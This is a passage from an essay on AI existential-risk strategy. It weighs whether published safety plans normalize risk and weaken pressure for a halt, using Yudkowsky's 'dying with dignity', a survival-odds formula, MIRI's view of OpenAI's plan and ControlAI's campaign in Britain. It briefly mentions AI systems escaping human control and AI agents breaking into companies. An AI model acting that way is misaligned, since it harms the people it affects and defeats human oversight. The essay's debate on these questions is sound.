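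No pessimist seems to have published the whole argument, though several people have published something close to part of it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, came closest to the claim about safeguards. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for "pacing" AI development, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that simply slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. If that is true, a slower race isn't worth even a tiny loss of support for a ban. But Miotti was arguing about what would prevent extinction, not about how voters react to half measures.

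A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used the term "safety washing" for something closer to the psychological premises, in which governments and companies pay just enough attention to safety to look responsible. The writer's main example was the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where the joint statement reduced safety to a paragraph on "trust and safety". The writer thought many people want to believe that the danger is under control and need only a token effort to reassure them. A harm-reduction plan could provide that reassurance. The writer still wanted worried people to prepare more plans, so that good ones would be ready if a disaster suddenly made politicians willing to act.

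A related objection is that the research itself could do harm, even if nobody ever read a plan. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-meant alignment work speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. He also thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, rather than the AI escaping control. If he is right, a plan that promises only alignment would reassure people without addressing the basic danger.

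### Turning the objection on dying with dignity

Yudkowsky's measure has no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a company's researchers warn that its next system will almost certainly kill everyone. The company adds one safeguard, which raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and then runs the system. It earns one more dignity point than it would have without the safeguard.

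Developers have heeded warnings and still gone ahead before. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated, and their report, dated 1946, found this very unlikely but still called for more work. The first test had taken place in July 1945. Häggström found a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI thought the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. In both cases checking was better than not checking, so Yudkowsky's measure would give some credit for it. But the measure doesn't determine whether the remaining doubt was small enough to go ahead.

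Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the measure at least makes the risk hard to hide. The imaginary company can't claim its dignity point without admitting that it thinks it has a 99.8 percent chance of killing everyone. Stopping would also earn far more points than adding the safeguard. If a halt would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 80 percent, it would earn about 12 bits, compared with one bit for the safeguard.

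This is a good answer as long as stopping is an option. Once the company has refused to stop, a person who follows the measure will recommend the safeguard, as a harm reducer would. Harm reducers can also be clearer about their limit. A reader objected that leaving out one of Hobbhahn's essential measures wouldn't make catastrophe nearly certain, and Hobbhahn agreed that he had put it badly. He meant that the risk would be clearly higher than humanity should accept. Yudkowsky could add a limit like this to his measure, but the 2022 post doesn't contain one.

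The post also gives developers an excuse. In Yudkowsky's imaginary scene at DeepMind, the managers carry on partly because they reason that nobody can do anything if the gloomy prophecies are true. A real manager could add Yudkowsky's prediction that holding back would only let Facebook destroy the world about a year later. An extra year for eight billion people is still worth a great deal, but a company is less likely to give up its business for a year's delay than for a real chance that everyone survives.

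MIRI's leaders now have a strong reply, because they publicly demand a halt that would bind Facebook too. That reply is a weaker defence of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" gives a manager a reason to stop and a reason to support a law that stops the company's rivals. "Everyone is going to die" gives neither, though both statements may be based on the same estimates. The pessimist from the earlier example gives humanity a 1 percent chance overall but a 60 percent chance under a lasting halt. If this person publishes only the 1 percent, readers can't tell that one political decision would make most of the difference. Publishing both figures is just as honest and doesn't provide the excuse.

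Yudkowsky also promised a hundred dignity points to anyone who earned humanity one, so a person can lose and still feel that they did well. A safety researcher who writes a warning might take comfort in having written it and not ask whether their presence also makes the company look responsible. Under Yudkowsky's measure, the researcher has lost humanity points if that side effect is large enough. But people aren't good at judging their own side effects, particularly when they have money or friendships at stake. One commenter on the post about safety washing was struck by how many people worried about AI work at AI companies, when few of them would start a virology company to handle dangerous viruses more carefully than its competitors.

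Being able to bear a loss can also help people keep working. In 2022, MIRI's leaders expected to lose, but by the following year they were campaigning for a halt. That is some evidence that dignity doesn't make people passive, but they had already spent much of their lives on the problem, and less committed readers may have reacted differently.

### How much lost pressure a plan can afford

Whether a plan does more harm than good depends on how much less likely it makes a halt, and on humanity's chances if no halt comes. Suppose that a halt has a 10 percent chance of happening and would give humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. A harm-reduction plan would double the odds of survival if there is no halt, and make no difference if there is one. (These figures are invented.)

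Someone who gives humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving without a halt should usually welcome the plan. It raises that chance to 9.5 percent, which raises their overall estimate of survival from 12.5 to 16.6 percent if a halt stays as likely as before. Publishing the plan would do harm on balance only if it cut the chance of a halt from 10 percent to less than about 4.2 percent, which would be a large effect for one document.

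Someone who gives humanity a 0.1 percent chance without a halt should be much more careful. Of their overall estimate of 8.09 percent, 8 points come from the possibility of a halt. The plan adds only 0.09 points, and publishing it would lose nearly all of that gain if it reduced the chance of a halt from 10 to 9.9 percent.

More generally, the largest fall in the chance of a halt that a plan can afford is

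d = (1 − h)(s′ − s) / (H − s′)

Before anyone publishes the plan, the chance of a halt is h and the chance of survival without a halt is s. After publication, the chance of survival without a halt is s′. The chance of survival under a halt is H, which must be higher than s′. If d is larger than h, the plan is worth having even if it reduces the chance of a halt to zero.

| Survival without a halt | The same, with the plan | The plan does harm if the chance of a halt falls below |
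|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 40% | never |

The last row starts from Lifland's estimate for a race between companies. Humanity's overall chance would be 30.5 percent without the plan and 40 percent with the plan but no possibility of a halt. In this example, the plan would raise the overall chance even without a possible halt for anyone whose starting estimate is above about 8.5 percent.

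So two people can agree about how much a plan reassures the public and still disagree about whether to publish it. Karnofsky, who puts the risk above 10 percent, isn't being careless when he offers a playbook, because by his estimates the safeguards are probably worth more than any public pressure he might weaken. A pessimist who accuses him of normalizing the risk may only be disagreeing with him about the odds.

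The objection is strongest for people who think humanity has almost no chance without a halt, but it applies equally to what they write. Suppose a pessimist in the top row of the table publishes an essay that persuades a few officials that a treaty is hopeless. If the essay lowers the chance of a halt by a little more than a tenth of a percentage point, it cancels the gain from one dignity point. In 2022, Yudkowsky may have lowered the chance of a halt by predicting that nobody would listen, or raised it by encouraging people to talk openly about the danger. Anyone who thinks a tenth of a percentage point is decisive against Greenblatt's plans has to worry about the same loss from pessimistic writing.

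Nobody can detect an effect that small, or even tell its direction. If readers' shock at the risk remaining under a plan made a halt a tenth of a point *more* likely, the plan would be worth nearly twice as much to the same pessimist.

The example also leaves out that much of the plans' research would still be useful under a halt, because people would have to solve alignment before they could safely end it. If a plan raised the chance of survival under a halt from 80 to 81 percent, this would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance, slightly more than the plan adds through the far more likely case where no halt comes. The pessimists' assumptions therefore give them a reason to support research that would help whether or not governments act, and to be most suspicious of plans that are useful only in a race.

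### MIRI's praise for OpenAI's plan

In 2022, MIRI's leaders strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish an alignment plan they thought was wrong. The plan, which OpenAI explained in a blog post, was roughly to use AI that wasn't fully aligned to help align more powerful AI. Rob Bensinger then wrote a post, at Yudkowsky's request and with Soares's help, saying they thought it was very important that OpenAI had a plan and had told people what it was.

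They gave practical reasons for publishing plans. Writing a plan down puts a company's main assumptions in one place, where people can notice that they conflict or that new evidence has made them outdated. Outsiders can criticise the plan, and companies may start competing to have the most sensible one. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans as well, with any sensitive details left vague. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a secret plan, good or bad. In 2025, Hobbhahn similarly asked AI companies to publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and civil society could improve them.

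This seems inconsistent with the normalization objection, but a company's plan differs from an outsider's. OpenAI was going to follow its approach anyway, so publishing it mainly opened the approach to criticism. When an independent researcher writes a plan for a company, the company may gain some respectability. MIRI's leaders were also praising OpenAI's openness, not the company itself. In the comments, Bensinger said that creating OpenAI and DeepMind had been a bad idea.

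The arithmetic suggests another explanation. MIRI's leaders thought a halt was out of reach in 2022. If they were right, a published plan could do little harm by making a halt less likely. Suppose the chance of a halt in the last example was only 0.1 percent, the same as the chance of survival without one. The plan would then be worth publishing even if it made a halt impossible. The objection became much more important after 2023, when MIRI started to think that governments might listen. MIRI's leaders could therefore have welcomed a plan in 2022 and worry about a similar one now without contradicting themselves.

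Some readers thought Bensinger should have shown the post to the companies before publishing it. He answered that the world is safer when well-informed people talk freely about AI companies' mistakes than when they are unusually cautious. If a bad plan makes the risk look normal, criticizing it publicly is a better remedy than asking people not to publish plans, because companies would then make the same plans in private.

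### Whether moderate requests weaken stronger ones

People can also make the danger look normal by not mentioning it. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's method, complains that most AI policy organisations worry too much about respectability. ControlAI tells politicians directly about the risk of extinction and asks them to take a public position. Alfour says experts warned him that he couldn't talk to politicians about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and that some advised him to discuss current issues instead. By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

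In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (2026), Miotti wrote that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. lgonza and a co-author reported that 125 members of British legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May. About three full-time staff did most of this work, and they started with no contacts in Parliament. Almost half of the politicians they met signed, not counting existing supporters.

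This is good evidence that the experts were wrong about what politicians can bear to hear. But the two people who wrote the assessment belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They also acknowledge that some lawmakers might have reached the same view without a briefing. The evidence about a halt is weaker, because the statement didn't call for one. It mentioned the risk of extinction and described superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, but called only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

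That makes the campaign a rough test of whether a moderate request weakens support for a stronger one. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, which would also restrict the "precursors" that developers might use to build superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). As of May, 93 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement.

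If the milder request had satisfied these lawmakers, far fewer of them would probably have backed a ban four months later. The request may even have prepared them to support one. But AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer, and those break-ins probably changed more minds than ControlAI's requests did. Nobody knows how many lawmakers would have supported a ban if ControlAI had asked for one from the start. ControlAI also warned about extinction all along, whereas the objection is about plans that make the remaining risk look tolerable.

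The assessment of ControlAI includes another suggestive case. A group called Zero Hour has campaigned since 2020 for a further climate law, although Britain already had binding climate legislation and a net zero target. It won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers, so the existing laws didn't stop many politicians from wanting another. But Zero Hour recruited them at about half ControlAI's speed, possibly because some politicians thought Parliament had already dealt with the problem.

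Asking for less hasn't brought quick results from the British government either. It told the lawmakers who wanted a ban that a ban wasn't the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it also rejected a power to switch off an AI model in an emergency, and Sobel's bill was unlikely to get much further without government support. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed their own ban, along with a moratorium on AI development until the country has safety regulations. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes the bills in both countries to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

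An experiment would give a better answer than these campaigns can. A group that already briefs lawmakers one at a time could randomly assign them to read no plan, a harm-reduction plan without its estimate of the remaining risk, or the same plan with the estimate. It would then ask all of them whether they supported a halt. If the plan lowered support only when the estimate was missing, putting the estimate on the first page could solve most of the problem. If the plan lowered support either way, the pessimists would have a much stronger case.

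### Risk that nobody agreed to

The objection also has a moral version that doesn't depend on these effects. On this version, a few researchers and companies have no right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept, even if their plan improves the odds. Häggström introduces the problem with a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everybody in the car. The driver asks the passengers first. In Häggström's view, the heads of AI companies are taking a much larger risk with eight billion people and have asked hardly any of them.

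Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson sets his own at 2 percent, because he thinks humanity faces many other dangers that AI might save it from. Häggström won't name his own figure, but he puts the present risk in double digits and thinks that is far too high. He also thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, and that they can't do this with their current tests.

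The dignity measure lacks a limit of this kind, but such a limit can also make risk look normal if people apply it to one release at a time. If each new system has a separate 2 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. Counting dignity points release by release would be even more misleading. Suppose safeguards cut the risk of each release from 2 to 1 percent. Each release then adds about one bit, so a developer could claim 70 bits after 69 releases. Over the whole series, the safeguards would have raised humanity's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, a gain of 1.6 bits. A developer could therefore report steady progress while humanity's chance of still being alive kept falling.

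Häggström doesn't think every individual can have a veto, since that would rule out almost any large project. He thinks companies need democratic consent instead, which would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He accepts that AI companies go ahead without that consent partly because they believe someone else will build the technology if they don't, but he doesn't think this excuses them. By the same reasoning, the managers in Yudkowsky's scene may be right that a rival is close behind, but that doesn't give them anyone's permission.

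Neither a harm-reduction plan nor dying with dignity can supply this consent, because improving people's odds isn't the same as asking them. But the need for consent is also a reason to publish risk estimates, since voters can't accept or reject a risk without knowing how large it is. A planner who kept an alarming estimate private to avoid normalizing the risk would take part of that decision away from them. Voters also need to know the alternatives, and a pessimist who tells them that a halt will never happen, when it might, leaves out the one most of them would probably want to consider.
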